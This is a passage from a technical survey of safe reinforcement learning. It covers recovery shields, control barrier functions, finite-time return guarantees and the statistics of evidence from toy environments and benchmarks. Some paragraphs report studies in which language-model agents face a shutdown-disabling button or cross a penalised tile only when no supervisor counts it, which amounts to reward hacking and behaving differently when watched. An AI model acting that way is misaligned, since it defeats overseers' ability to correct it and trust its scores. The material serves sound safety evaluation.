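RECREG learns its backup policy instead of needing a ready-made one. It trains this policy to minimise the probability of ever failing, alongside a task policy that maximises reward. Its check estimates the probability of failure if the backup policy takes over after the proposed action, as Zhang and colleagues' critic does but Recovery RL's does not. If that probability is below εₜ, the agent takes the action.

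Goodall and Belardinelli prove a version of the same theorem. In their version, the total risk should be at most ε if the backup policy's risk from the start is below ε and the per-step limits add up to at most ε. The proof misses a case where the total risk can exceed ε. Suppose ε is 1%, and the backup policy acts first and fails on that step in 0.9% of runs. The shield can still allow later actions whose risks add up to another 0.9%, so about 1.8% of runs fail. The true limit is therefore 2ε, unless the designer also counts the backup policy's own risk toward the ε total. Goodall's theorem doesn't have this problem because its agent starts in I, where the backup policy has no risk.

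RECREG estimates the probability of failure in one of three ways, depending on what the designer knows. In **exact** mode, the designer supplies all the transition probabilities, and a computer calculates the risks before training starts. In **model-based** mode, the agent estimates the transition probabilities by counting what happens after each action, then calculates the risks from those estimates. In **model-free** mode, the agent learns the risks directly from experience, without using transition probabilities. The table shows what can be guaranteed in each mode, with results from a small Pac-Man game in which the target was 99% safe episodes.

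| Mode | What it needs | When the risk limit applies | Safe episodes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact | all transition probabilities | from the first training step | 99.7% | 0.995 |
| model-based | enough visits to every state and action | after those visits, with a stated confidence | 98.4% | 0.063 |
| model-free | unlimited visits to every state and action | once learning has converged | 89.4% | 0.912 |
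| no shield | – | never | 39.6% | 0.989 |

The theorem for both learning modes also assumes that the danger of an action becomes apparent within a fixed number of steps. This assumption is often reasonable, and Zhang and colleagues make a similar one.

The number of visits is a bigger obstacle. The coarse cart model from the section on shields has 28 states and three actions, or 84 combinations. With a permitted risk of 1% per step, a horizon of five steps and 99% confidence, the formula in Goodall and Belardinelli's proof requires about 14 million visits to each combination. The combinations include speeding up right in front of the wall, so the agent has to crash many times before the safety guarantee takes effect. For a physical machine, the visits would therefore have to take place in a simulator.

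The model-free theorem has a similar difficulty. It requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, but an effective shield blocks the dangerous actions. The theorem also doesn't bound how long learning takes to converge, so it can't be used to certify the policy a designer has at the end of a training run.

The experiments fit this pattern. Goodall and Belardinelli tested the two learning modes on nine tasks with few enough states to list in a table, and measured safety over the last 100 episodes of ten training runs. Each mode met all four safety targets of 95% or 96% but only one of the five 99% targets, although some of the misses were within the margin of error. Exact mode met three of its four targets and missed the fourth by about one percentage point, also within the margin of error. In the Pac-Man game, model-based mode came close to the safety target but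 scored almost nothing, probably because it had too little data and so had to treat most useful actions as dangerous.

How the designer divides the risk also affects the score. Dividing ε equally among the checks wastes much of the budget, because each check counts the risk of the entire way back, and the next check counts most of that risk again. RECREG can instead track how much of the budget remains and subtract only the risk of failing on the next step.

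### Returning by a deadline

A shield can also guarantee that the agent returns in time. RECREG accepts any rule that can be monitored by a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed list of internal states. For the rule "leave the strip within ten steps", the automaton is the step counter from the earlier deadline proof, with a "violated" state for counts above ten. Goodall and Belardinelli add the automaton's state to the agent's state and treat "violated" as the failure set, so a shield that avoids failure also guarantees that the agent meets the deadline. It stops the cart from entering the strip if the cart might not get out in time.

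The extra memory makes the problem larger. Twelve automaton states would turn the coarse cart model's 28 states into 336. For problems too large for tables, Goodall and Belardinelli use a neural network that learns to predict the game. They tested it on Seaquest, an Atari game about rescuing divers by submarine, with the rule that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The violation rate was 86% lower than with the same learning algorithm and no shield, and the score was similar. But the shield permitted a risk of 1% at every step, and an episode can last 27,000 steps. The theorem gives no guarantee for a whole game because the sum of the risks exceeds 100% after 100 steps.

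### Coming back from outside

Shields keep an agent inside a set of recoverable states. A gust of wind or a model error can still push the agent outside the set the designer intended, and some barrier functions also guarantee that it will return.

The barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −αh also applies outside the safe set. There h is negative, so the right-hand side is positive and h must rise, at a rate that increases with the agent's distance outside the set as measured by h. The agent therefore moves back toward the safe set. Applying the condition outside the set also gives the robustness to errors in the dynamics that Xu and colleagues study. If an unmodelled disturbance makes h fall by up to δ per second more than expected, an agent that started inside can leave the set, but h never drops below −δ/α. Both results require that some available action satisfies the condition outside the set as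 well as inside.

The cart at 3.5 m and 4 m/s has no such action. With h = d − v²/4, it has h = −0.5, and with α = 1 the required braking is

u ≥ 2(1 − αh/v) = 2(1 + 0.5/4) = 2.25 m/s².

The guarantee of return fails because it requires braking at 2 + α/4 m/s², and the brakes deliver only 2 m/s². A smaller α doesn't help, because the requirement is above 2 m/s² for every positive α. Under full braking, h stays at −0.5 until the cart hits the wall.

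Better mathematics can't fix this, because the set with h ≥ 0 is already the cart's viability kernel. To guarantee that the agent can return after leaving the safe set, a designer has to choose a smaller set, which leaves a margin for recovery.

For example, let the safe set contain the states from which the cart can stop by braking gently, at 1 m/s². Then h = d − v²/2, and the barrier condition for a cart moving forwards becomes u ≥ 1 − αh/v. At 7 m and 4 m/s, h is −1, so the cart can no longer stop by braking gently, but it can still stop easily under full braking. With α = 1, the condition requires braking at 1.25 m/s², which the brakes can deliver.

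Attraction still doesn't guarantee that the cart stops before the wall. The condition only makes the shortfall shrink in proportion to e^(−αt), so h approaches zero but may never reach it. If the cart always brakes as little as the condition allows, it hits the wall after about 3.3 seconds at 0.27 m/s, even though it has satisfied the condition at every moment and never braked harder than 1.25 m/s².

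### Finite-time barrier functions

What the cart needs is a return that finishes. *Continuous Reachability Task Transition Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) describes a condition that guarantees one:

dh/dt ≥ −γ · sign(h) · |h|^ρ, with γ > 0 and 0 ≤ ρ < 1.

Outside the set, h must now rise at a rate of at least γ|h|^ρ. Near the edge, this is much faster than before. For h = −0.01, γ = 1 and ρ = ½, it is 0.1 per second, where the ordinary condition with α = 1 asks for 0.01. Solving the equation shows that an agent starting at h₀ < 0 is back within

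|h₀|^(1 − ρ) / (γ(1 − ρ))

seconds. For the cart at 7 m this is 2 seconds. The condition again requires 1.25 m/s² at first, but after 2 seconds the cart is back in the safe set, 1.4 m from the wall and moving at 1.7 m/s, and it can stop gently from there.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-time Convergent Control Barrier Functions with Feasibility Guarantees*, point out two weaknesses of this approach. The required rate changes infinitely steeply at h = 0, so a real controller may chatter, switching rapidly back and forth at the edge. And designers usually ignore the limits of the motors. The paper's solution is to aim slightly inside the set, at h = r for some r > 0, and to use the ordinary attraction condition with a rate k. The agent may never reach h = r, but it passes h = 0 on the way. It does so within t seconds if

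r ≥ (r − h₀)e^(−kt).

For the cart at 7 m, r = 0.5 and k = 0.55 guarantee a return within 2 seconds, and the cart must brake at about 1.21 m/s² at the start.

Li and colleagues also give a test for whether the motors are strong enough. It compares the hardest demand with the weakest response over all states between the starting value of h and zero. Passing the test proves that a suitable action always exists, but one may still exist when the test fails. The gently braking cart fails because the test includes states where it is moving slowly right next to the wall and can't raise h fast enough. A cart starting from 7 m at 4 m/s returns to the safe set without entering those states.

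Sometimes the exact time of return matters. Automated cars on a roundabout often enter a new section without a safe gap for the next merging point, and they have to restore the gap before they get there. *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking* (Chen, Cassandras and colleagues, 2026) lets the designer draw a curve for h that starts at its present value and reaches zero at a chosen moment. The controller then follows the curve exactly, if the car's engine and brakes allow it. This avoids needlessly harsh braking but keeps the car outside the safe set until the last permitted moment, which is fine if the danger lies only at the merging point, though an earlier return is better if every second outside carries some risk.

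A quick recovery may also not last. In *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen, Smolka and colleagues (2023) give the example of a car that steers sharply back into its lane, overshoots and leaves it again. Their controller calculates the best available combinations of recovery time and durability, and a separate rule chooses between them.

Hassan, Selvaratnam and Sandberg, in *On Resilience Guarantees by Finite-Time Robust Control Barrier Functions*, prove both safety and recovery. They assume that an unknown disturbance normally stays below a known bound, and add a margin for it to the finite-time condition. While the bound holds, a system that starts in the safe set stays there. If the disturbance exceeds the bound, the system may leave the set, but it returns in finite time once the disturbance falls back below the bound. In a simulated five-node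 power grid, the voltages had to stay within 2 volts of 230. Two large disturbances pushed them out of that range, and they returned both times.

This is the convergence half of fault tolerance. The theorem assumes that in every state the system can reach, some action satisfies the condition, so it doesn't limit how far a large disturbance may push the system before it starts to return. The gently braking cart can recover from a shove that leaves it at 7 m and 4 m/s, but not from one that leaves it at 3.5 m and the same speed.

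## What an experiment in a toy environment can show

The experimenter knows every rule of a toy environment and can repeat a run exactly, so a toy experiment can settle some questions more firmly than a test on a real machine. Other questions stay open no matter how many episodes the experimenter runs.

### What each kind of claim needs

Suppose a simulated cart earns points for arriving early and learns to cut through a hazardous strip. One such run shows that training on this reward can produce a policy that takes the shortcut, but not how often that happens.

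One run can also refute a general claim. SafeExplorer's simulated walker fell about three times as often with a weak recovery controller as with none, which refutes the claim that adding a recovery controller never makes training more dangerous. The result counts even though the walker is unrealistic, because the claim covers every agent. The simulation is only a reason to doubt the narrower claim that this never happens on real robots.

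A claim about causes needs a comparison in which only one thing changes, and simulators are very good for this. The experimenter can run the cart twice with the same starting states and the same gusts of wind, once with the alarm and once without, which nobody can do on a real floor. To show that one learning method beats another, the experimenter also has to put equal effort into tuning both and train each several times, because many algorithms do well with one random seed and badly with the next.

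| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The agent can do this | one run in which it does |
| This general rule is false | one counterexample that the rule covers |
| This component reduces crashes here | runs that differ only in that component |
| Method A beats method B here | several training runs of each, with equal tuning |
| The agent never fails in this world | a proof, or a check of every possible case |
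| The deployed agent fails in fewer than x% of runs | many independent runs under the conditions of deployment |

If a world is finite and its rules are known, it can be possible to prove that an agent never fails. In the coarse cart model from the section on shields, for example, a computer can run a fixed policy from every permitted state, follow every possible outcome, and list all the states the cart can reach. If the list contains no crash, the cart never crashes. This proof needs no statistics, but like a shield's guarantee, it applies only to the rules of that model.

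### Gridworlds and simulated robots

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small grids, none larger than 10 by 10 cells, that each isolate one safety problem. The agent moves up, down, left or right. In most of the grids it loses a point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. Each grid also has a **performance function**, a second score that the agent never sees and that measures what the designers want. In the boat race grid, for example, the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, while the performance function measures its progress round the track. An agent that steps back and forth over one arrow earns as much reward as one that completes the course, but makes no progress round the track.

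In other grids the two scores are the same, and the difficulty comes from something else, such as a change between training and test. In the lava grid, the agent learns to reach its goal by crossing a bridge over a lake of lava, and the test shifts the bridge by one cell. After a million training steps, two standard learning algorithms averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points in the test. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for a whole episode.

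Leike and colleagues suggest using the grids as "minimal safety checks", since an algorithm that behaves unsafely in such a simple world is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one. That is reasonable, but an algorithm can also fail for reasons peculiar to gridworlds. For instance, both algorithms needed a lot of tuning because random moves explore a grid inefficiently. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it because, as Leike and colleagues point out, a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove that there is none.

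They trained each algorithm with 20 random seeds and removed the worst quarter of the runs, mainly because one algorithm was unstable. This didn't weaken their finding, since the remaining agents still failed and the removed ones had done worse. In a paper reporting success, however, the same step could hide the most important result, because the five removed runs might be the only ones that produced dangerous agents.

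An agent can also get a good score for the wrong reason. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote the gridworlds as text and gave them to language models. In one grid, a tile on the way to the goal shuts the agent down half the time, and a button disables the shutdown. A safe agent leaves the button alone. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a hidden score of 41, about the maximum, but its written reasoning showed that it mistook the tile for an item to collect. After the shutdown, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up". The score is evidence that this model rarely interfered with the shutdown in this grid, but not that it accepts being shut down.

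Safety Gymnasium, the set of tasks mentioned earlier, replaces the grid with simulated physics (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Its robots, such as a car and a four-legged Ant, move to goals, push boxes or press buttons among hazard zones, pillars, fragile vases and moving obstacles. Touching one of these adds to a cost but doesn't end the run. Experimenters report reward and cost separately and compare the average cost with a set limit.

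"Safe" in this literature therefore often means "within budget on average". *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer, much faster benchmark of the same type and defines a policy as safe if its average cost per episode is below 25. If each step over a speed limit costs 1, a simulated humanoid that speeds for 24 steps in every episode is safe by this definition.

The ranking of methods also depends on the task, so a claim that one method is safer than another needs to name the task. When Ji and colleagues had a car drive to goals, a version of PPO with an adjustable penalty used 39% of the cost limit and Constrained Policy Optimization used 163%. When a race car drove in circles, the PPO version used 190% and Constrained Policy Optimization used 81%. Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe-RL methods on eight tasks, with ten training runs each, and none was best on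 every task.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose an agent completes n test episodes without a failure. If its true failure rate is p per episode and the episodes are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives 29, 299 and 2,995 as the numbers of clean trials needed for the first three round figures below.

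| Failure rate to exclude, with 95% confidence | Clean independent episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| one in a million | about 3 million |
| one in a billion | about 3 billion |

If one of 1,000 episodes fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.47%, compared with about 0.3% if none fail. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on object detection for vehicles, notes that the required number of failure-free trials is a minimum, since any failure means more trials are needed. A real cart making ten-second runs day and night would take 347 days to complete 3 million of them. A simulated cart might take an afternoon, but the resulting bound would apply only to the simulation.

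The formula uses the number of independent trials, which is easy to overestimate. A cart's 1,000-step episode is one trial, because each step starts where the last one ended. If the cart and its environment are both deterministic, a thousand runs from the same starting state also count as one trial.

For learning agents, the number of training runs also limits what an experiment can show. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports near-zero violations in several Safety Gymnasium tasks with speed limits, based on five training runs per task and 300 test episodes for each trained policy. Suppose all 1,500 episodes in one of these tasks were free of violations. The upper bound on the violation rate for those five policies taken together would be 0.2% per episode. But anyone who uses the method will train a new policy, and only five trials test the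 claim that training produces safe policies. If all five policies are safe, the upper bound on the chance that a training run produces an unsafe one is still 45%. Even if one training run in three produced a dangerous policy, all five runs would turn out safe 13% of the time.

The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) calls for randomly chosen test cases and notes that the cases a developer already has often don't follow the distribution found in operation. If the cart starts at least 8 m from the wall in every test but sometimes starts at 4.5 m in use, even a million successful tests provide no evidence about the starts from 4.5 m.

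A partial proof can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a program proved correct for all but a fraction w of its inputs. The tester then has to sample only from the remaining inputs, and needs fewer samples by a factor of 1/w. For example, suppose a proof covers 99% of the cart's runs and the target is one failure in a million. The other 1% of runs may then fail at a rate of up to one in 10,000, so about 30,000 runs of that kind without a failure are enough, compared with 3 million for testing alone. If the proof leaves out less than one run in a million, the designer doesn't need to test at all, as long as the model behind the proof is right.

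### Zero violations on a 5-by-5 grid

*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) reports an agent with a violation probability of exactly zero. The agent has to cross a 5-by-5 grid whose middle column contains three hazardous cells, with a gap at either end. At each step, one controller picks a direction and another picks one of two modes. In Normal mode, the agent moves as intended 70% of the time and otherwise slips in another direction or stays put. In Shield mode, it moves as intended only 60% of the time, but it stays where it is whenever it would otherwise enter a hazardous cell.

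Lin and colleagues trained the agent for 150,000 steps with each of 100 random seeds. They evaluated the resulting policies by calculating the probability of every outcome over 60 decisions, rather than by running them. The calculation stopped when the agent reached the goal or a hazardous cell. Two earlier safe-RL methods, with the same actions available, had high violation probabilities and reached the goal less often.

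On this grid, the zero average is much better evidence than a clean test record because it comes from an exhaustive check, which proves that all 100 policies are safe. An average of 100 probabilities can be zero only if every one of them is zero. The limit of 60 decisions doesn't weaken the proof, because the model has only 23 states. If a fixed policy could ever reach a hazardous cell before the goal, it could do so in at most 22 steps, and the calculated probability would be above zero.

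The 100 training runs used different seeds but the same grid. By the zero-failure formula, they show with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of training runs on this grid would produce an unsafe policy, but they don't support any claim about other grids. With the same start and goal, there are 1,771 ways to place three hazardous cells, and Lin and colleagues used one of them. Because the grid is so small, it would be feasible and useful to train and check an agent on all the other placements too.

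Some of the safety is also built into the environment. In Shield mode the agent can't enter a hazardous cell whatever it has learned, so a fixed rule of always choosing Shield would have zero violation probability without any training. The algorithm learned to choose Shield wherever Normal was dangerous, which the two other methods didn't manage. But the comparison doesn't include the fixed rule, so it can't show whether learning when to use Shield is better than always using it.

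The zero doesn't include violations during training. Throughout training, the agent picks its mode at random in 10% of its steps, and half of those picks are Normal. It therefore takes at least about 7,500 steps in Normal mode, some of them presumably next to a hazard, and Lin and colleagues don't count any violations that result. Their theorem also guarantees safety only for the policy that training approaches in the long run, not for the policy the agent has when training stops. The calculation shows that these 100 final policies are safe on this grid.

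Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a car task derived from Safety Gymnasium, again with zero violations. They reduced the simulator to 169 safe states and one unsafe state. Because the car starts each decision from a standard position, heading and speed, small errors never build up as they would in the full simulator. The convergence theorem also requires that the agent can get from any safe state to any other under any policy, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the car model doesn't meet this condition. The zero-violation result applies to the 170-state model, and making the same claim about the simulated car would require testing it in the full simulator.

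### Learning from one-bit warnings

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tests whether a language model can work out hidden safety rules from warnings that indicate only that an action was dangerous. The model plans an episode, sees which steps triggered a warning, and after three episodes writes down rules for the next round. The experiment used three rounds, five gridworlds and three runs per gridworld.

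In a grid where a box blocks the way, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that entering the box's cell from the north is dangerous and entering it from the west is safe. This is correct, because pushing the box down traps it in a corner. A language model can therefore turn a few one-bit warnings into an accurate rule. One clear success is enough to show this, and Gallego has several. The model's training data may have included descriptions of these grids, which were seven or eight years old, but without warnings it kept taking the dangerous route, so any memory of them wasn't enough for it to avoid that route.

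The experiment is too small to estimate how often the method works. Each grid had nine episodes in the final round, and nine clean episodes out of nine would still allow a failure rate of 28%. Gallego reports a median of zero warnings in each of the five grids for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the median of three runs can be zero even when one run fails completely. This happened in the box grid, where one run ended with the agent pushing the box into the corner in every episode.

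Counting warnings also misses some unsafe behaviour. In another grid, a tile carries a penalty of 30 points. The hidden score always includes the penalty, while the visible reward includes it only if a supervisor is present. A step triggers a warning when its hidden score is lower than its visible reward. When the supervisor is present, the two are equal, so the agent can cross the tile without a warning. An agent that always takes the safe route gets a hidden score of 41, and one that always crosses the tile gets 17. The three Claude runs scored 41, 25 and 17, so in two of them the agent was still crossing the tile at the end, although the median number of warnings was zero.

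Gallego also claims that reflecting on reward alone makes agents less safe and that reflection needs a separate safety signal. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect. After every episode, including the dangerous ones, the reward-only agents read "No safety warnings", followed by a question about which episodes had triggered warnings. The experiment therefore compares true warnings with false reassurance, rather than with no safety information. A cleaner version would leave out both the line and the question. In the boat race grid, the reward-only agent's visible reward fell from 10 to −5 along with its hidden score, so it had got worse at the task rather than found a way to exploit the reward.

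The warnings come from the hidden score, which is more reliable than any real monitor. Gallego found that false warnings on half of all harmless steps lowered the hidden score by 15% on average, but by 59% in the supervisor grid. Gallego didn't test missed warnings, but expects them to do more harm.

### Recovery times without the failures

Recovery experiments have a statistical trap of their own. Suppose an experimenter tests two recovery mechanisms on 100 hazard entries each.

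| | Mechanism A | Mechanism B |
|---|---|---|
| Returned to safety | 95 | 70 |
| Mean steps to return | 10 | 5 |
| Crashed | 5 | 30 |

B's mean recovery time is half of A's, but B fails six times as often. The mean covers only the carts that recovered, and this **survivorship bias** can produce the whole difference in speed. Suppose 70 of the carts enter the strip slowly, and both mechanisms get each of them out in 5 steps. Another 25 enter fast. A gets each of these out in 24 steps, while B loses them all. The last five crash under both mechanisms. B's mean is then 5 steps, and A's is (70 × 5 + 25 × 24)/95 = 10. A was never slower than B on any cart, and its mean is higher only because it includes the 25 fast carts that B lost.

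A designer who tunes a mechanism for a low mean recovery time could therefore lower the mean by letting the difficult carts crash. A safer measure is the share of all entries that have returned by each deadline. This share is 70% for both mechanisms after 5 steps, but by 24 steps it is 95% for A and still 70% for B.

A designer who needs a single number can count each crash as a recovery of F steps. The mean recovery times are then 9.5 + 0.05F steps for A and 3.5 + 0.3F for B, so A is better when F is above 24. With F at 50, the means are 12 and 18.5 steps. But the choice of F is arbitrary and a crash isn't really a long recovery, so the crash rate belongs next to any such figure.

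Some carts may be neither safe nor crashed when the episode ends. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive at the end of a trial, and their methods can estimate recovery times from both finished and unfinished cases. These methods assume that the unfinished cases would have continued much like the others. A crashed cart won't return to safety, so treating it as unfinished would bring the bias back.

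Leaving runs out is sometimes legitimate. In the off-switch grid, both Leike and colleagues and Gallego score only the episodes without a shutdown. A coin toss decides whether the tile shuts the agent down, and an agent that accepts the risk shouldn't lose points for bad luck. But leaving runs out makes a comparison of recovery times misleading, because the mechanism under test influences which runs drop out.

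### Designing a recovery experiment

To find out whether a new recovery policy makes the simulated cart safer, a designer needs two experiments, one on recovery alone and one on the complete agent.

To compare recovery policies, the designer can save the simulator's state whenever a cart enters the strip, then start every policy from the same saved states. Otherwise, a policy can look good just because its carts happened to enter slowly. Many of the saved states should have entry speeds near 2 m/s, the highest speed from which a cart can recover on a dry floor. Almost any policy can recover a cart that enters at 0.3 m/s, and none can recover one that enters at 3 m/s, so entries at those speeds do little to show which policy is better.

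The comparison needs an **ablation**, which repeats the same runs without the component under test. *R-BED* recommends testing with the control on and off under otherwise identical conditions, then dividing the upper bound on harm with the control by the lower bound without it. For example, suppose 300 of 1,000 matched entries end in a crash without the recovery policy and 30 do with it. The 95% upper bound on the crash rate is about 4% with the policy, and the 95% lower bound is about 28% without it. The designer can therefore claim only that no more than about a seventh of the crashes remain, although the ratio of the raw counts is a tenth.

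A crude substitute for the learned recovery policy, such as full braking until the cart stops, is also worth testing. If it prevents as many crashes, the benefit came from interrupting the task policy, not from anything the recovery policy learned. Always choosing Shield would have been such a substitute on the 5-by-5 grid.

For every entry, the designer records whether the cart returned, crashed or was still in the strip at the deadline, and how long it took. The designer has to fix the deadline beforehand, because otherwise they can pick the one that makes the new policy look best.

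The second experiment lets the complete agents run freely and counts entries into the strip, crashes and completed deliveries per 1,000 steps. This is the only way to notice a cart that recovers faster but enters the strip three times as often. The designer has to train the task policy afresh with each recovery policy, because a cart trained with the old one hasn't learned that shortcuts now have milder consequences. Each version needs several training runs. Tomilin and colleagues found that their confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five runs and slowly after that, and they settled on ten. The crash count should include crashes from training both the task policy and the recovery policy.

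Both experiments should also vary the dynamics. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provides a simulator for this, which can add repeatable disturbances to a robot's commands, sensor readings and mass. For the cart, the floor is the obvious thing to vary. On a dry floor, a cart that enters the strip at 1.9 m/s and pushes back fully stops 10 cm from the wall. On the wet floor, it hits the wall at 0.64 m/s.

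Results are best reported separately for each floor. If nine runs in ten are on a dry floor, the overall average can look excellent even though every fast entry on the wet floor ends in a crash. It also helps to hold a few floors out of tuning, as Leike and colleagues did with the shifted bridge. Success on those floors is some evidence that the policy can cope with changes it wasn't tuned for, but only changes of the kind the simulator can produce. Showing that the result carries over to a real cart requires evidence from real floors.

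## Why proofs and toy results can fail in a deployed agent

A proof and a simulated run both use the same kind of equations to model the cart. If the model leaves out something important, the deployed agent can crash even if the proof is correct and the experiment flawless.

A modest error in the model can be enough to break a safety guarantee. On a dry floor, a cart moving at 4 m/s toward a wall 4 m away can just stop in time if its brakes slow it at 2 m/s². If wear has made the brakes 25% weaker, they slow it at only 1.5 m/s². Over 4 m, that reduces the square of the speed by 12, from 16 to 4, so the cart hits the wall at 2 m/s. A simulator that still modeled the original brakes would show the cart stopping in time on every run.

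### What can differ in deployment

The table shows how seven kinds of difference affect two claims about the cart. The first is a proof that a safety filter stops a cart moving at 4 m/s by starting full braking 4 m from the wall. The second is a measurement showing that carts entering the hazardous strip at 1.5 m/s got out in 1.5 seconds.

| What differs | Example | Proved stop from 4 m | Measured recovery in 1.5 s |
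|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | brakes 25% weaker | hits the wall at 2 m/s | takes 2 s |
| Sensing | distance reads 0.3 m too high | brakes late, hits at 1.1 m/s | takes 1.9 s, but the cart records 1.5 s |
| Delay | brakes act 0.1 s late | hits at 1.3 m/s | takes 1.7 s |
| Starting states | starts at 3.5 m, or enters the strip at 2.5 m/s | hits at 1.4 m/s | never recovers, hits at 1.5 m/s |
| Other agents | a truck comes towards the cart at 1 m/s, or somebody stands behind it | meets the truck after 1 s, closing at 3 m/s | still 1.5 s, but the cart may back into the person |
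| Failure set | hard braking tips the load over | still true, with the load on the floor | still 1.5 s, with the load on the floor |
| Policy | retraining makes the cart drive faster | still true if the filter checks every action | longer, because the cart enters the strip faster |

Most of these differences undermine both the proof and the measurement. Retraining undermines only the measurement, because the filter's proof doesn't depend on the driving policy. The same is true of any change within the limits that a proof allows for. Suppose a designer has proved that the cart is safe on every floor that reduces its braking by at most 0.4 m/s². If the share of wet floors then rises from 10% to 90%, the proof still holds, but the mean recovery time rises from about 1.54 to 1.84 seconds.

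A rare event can invalidate a worst-case proof without changing the usual recovery time. If one visit in 10,000 to the strip happens on an oil patch where the brakes deliver only 0.5 m/s², the cart crashes on that visit. The proof no longer covers the cart's real floor, but the mean recovery time of the other 9,999 visits stays the same.

Sensor errors are a particular problem because they can also corrupt the evidence of their effects. A cart that reads its distance 0.3 m too high detects the strip late and registers leaving it too early. The recovery time in its own log would not change.

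### A correct model and a slow controller

A safety guarantee can fail even with an exact model of the machine if the proof assumes a faster controller than the one deployed. A filter based on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability lets the policy act until the system reaches the edge of the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which failure may be unavoidable. The proof assumes that the filter can take over at that instant, but real controllers act at intervals.

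*Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) tests a safety filter on a simulated car that steers among four round obstacles at 0.3 m/s. The driving policy deliberately ignored the obstacles, so safety depended on the filter. Although the filter had an exact model and perfect sensing, only 5 to 11 runs out of 100 were safe when it updated every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. Between updates, the car entered states from which the filter could no longer prevent a collision.

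Borquez instead triggers the filter in every state from which the car could reach the tube within one interval. This raised the number of safe runs to between 67 and 86 out of 100. The paper also gives a proof that the earlier trigger guarantees safety, but the remaining collisions in simulation contradict it. One step assumes that the evasive policy keeps the car out of the tube once it takes over, which is true only if the car can adjust its steering continuously. Rounding may also have contributed to the collisions, since the median overlap with an obstacle was smaller than the 2 cm spacing of the grid. Borquez acknowledges that the method provides no guarantee.

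### A world that doesn't wait

Grid worlds usually pause while the agent chooses its next move. This makes little difference for a controller that needs a millisecond, but a large AI model can take many seconds. In *RT-SAFE*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested eight vision-language models, which take in images and text, by having them control a delivery agent in a simulated city. The agent follows pavements and crossings among pedestrians and vehicles, and at each step the model picks one of 16 moves, turns or waits. The city pauses while the model chooses in static mode, but keeps moving in real-time mode. Each model attempted the same 36 routes in both modes, with as many pedestrians and vehicles as the benchmark allows.

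| Per episode, averaged over eight models | Static | Real time |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it without any safety event | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions while acting | 3.31 | 6.38 |
| Collisions while choosing | 0 | 34.31 |
| Contacts with trip, oil or water hazards | 1.35 | 1.79 |
| Traffic violations | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The task completion rate did not reveal the problem. Contacts with fixed hazards rose by only a third, because hazards such as oil patches don't move while the model computes its next action. Collisions rose twelvefold, mostly because pedestrians walked into an agent waiting for its next instruction. Collisions during movement also nearly doubled, probably because the scene had changed since the model last observed it.

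The ranking of the models also changed, so the static results were a poor guide to which model was safest in real time. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling had the fewest collisions in static mode but came fifth in real time. Claude Fable 5.1 went from fifth to first, and Grok 4.6 went from third to last. The exact order is uncertain, though, because results varied between runs. When Xu and colleagues repeated eight of the real-time routes with different random seeds, Inkling averaged 32.9 collisions with a standard deviation of 10.4.

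The 40 collisions don't mean that 40 people were injured, because the simulator can count one long contact several times. The instructions also differed between the modes, and in real time they encouraged the model to choose shorter moves, which lead to more decisions and therefore more waiting. These problems affect the size of the increase, but they can't explain the 34 collisions that happened while the models were choosing a move.

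Xu and colleagues found that raising the models' reasoning effort above the default increased collisions overall. Collisions during movement fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per episode, so the decisions may have been a little better, but collisions during the longer waits rose from 34.3 to 56.1. Fable's average response time rose from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds, and its collisions more than tripled.

RT-SAFE is also a simulation, in which the agent loses a fixed 6 seconds after most collisions during a move. Xu and colleagues chose this number so that a collision would take as long as several ordinary moves. The benchmark can therefore be used to compare how often agents need to recover, but not to measure how long a real robot would take to get up.

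A simulator that includes the delay can also help reduce its effects. Xu and colleagues trained a small model on recorded runs with a 3-second delay before each action. On two maps it had not seen in training, it had 2.0 collisions per 100 m of progress, compared with 17.8 for the same model without training. Both had the same delay, so the trained model had learned to choose actions that were still reasonable 3 seconds later.

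### From simulation to hardware

Researchers have to run the same policies on a real machine to find out how much of a simulated safety result carries over. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with three learned policies for a robot arm. The tasks were picking an object out of clutter and opening a drawer without knocking over what stood in front of it. Each policy ran 30 times in simulation and 30 times on the real arm under each of four conditions, which gave 12 pairs of simulated and real results.

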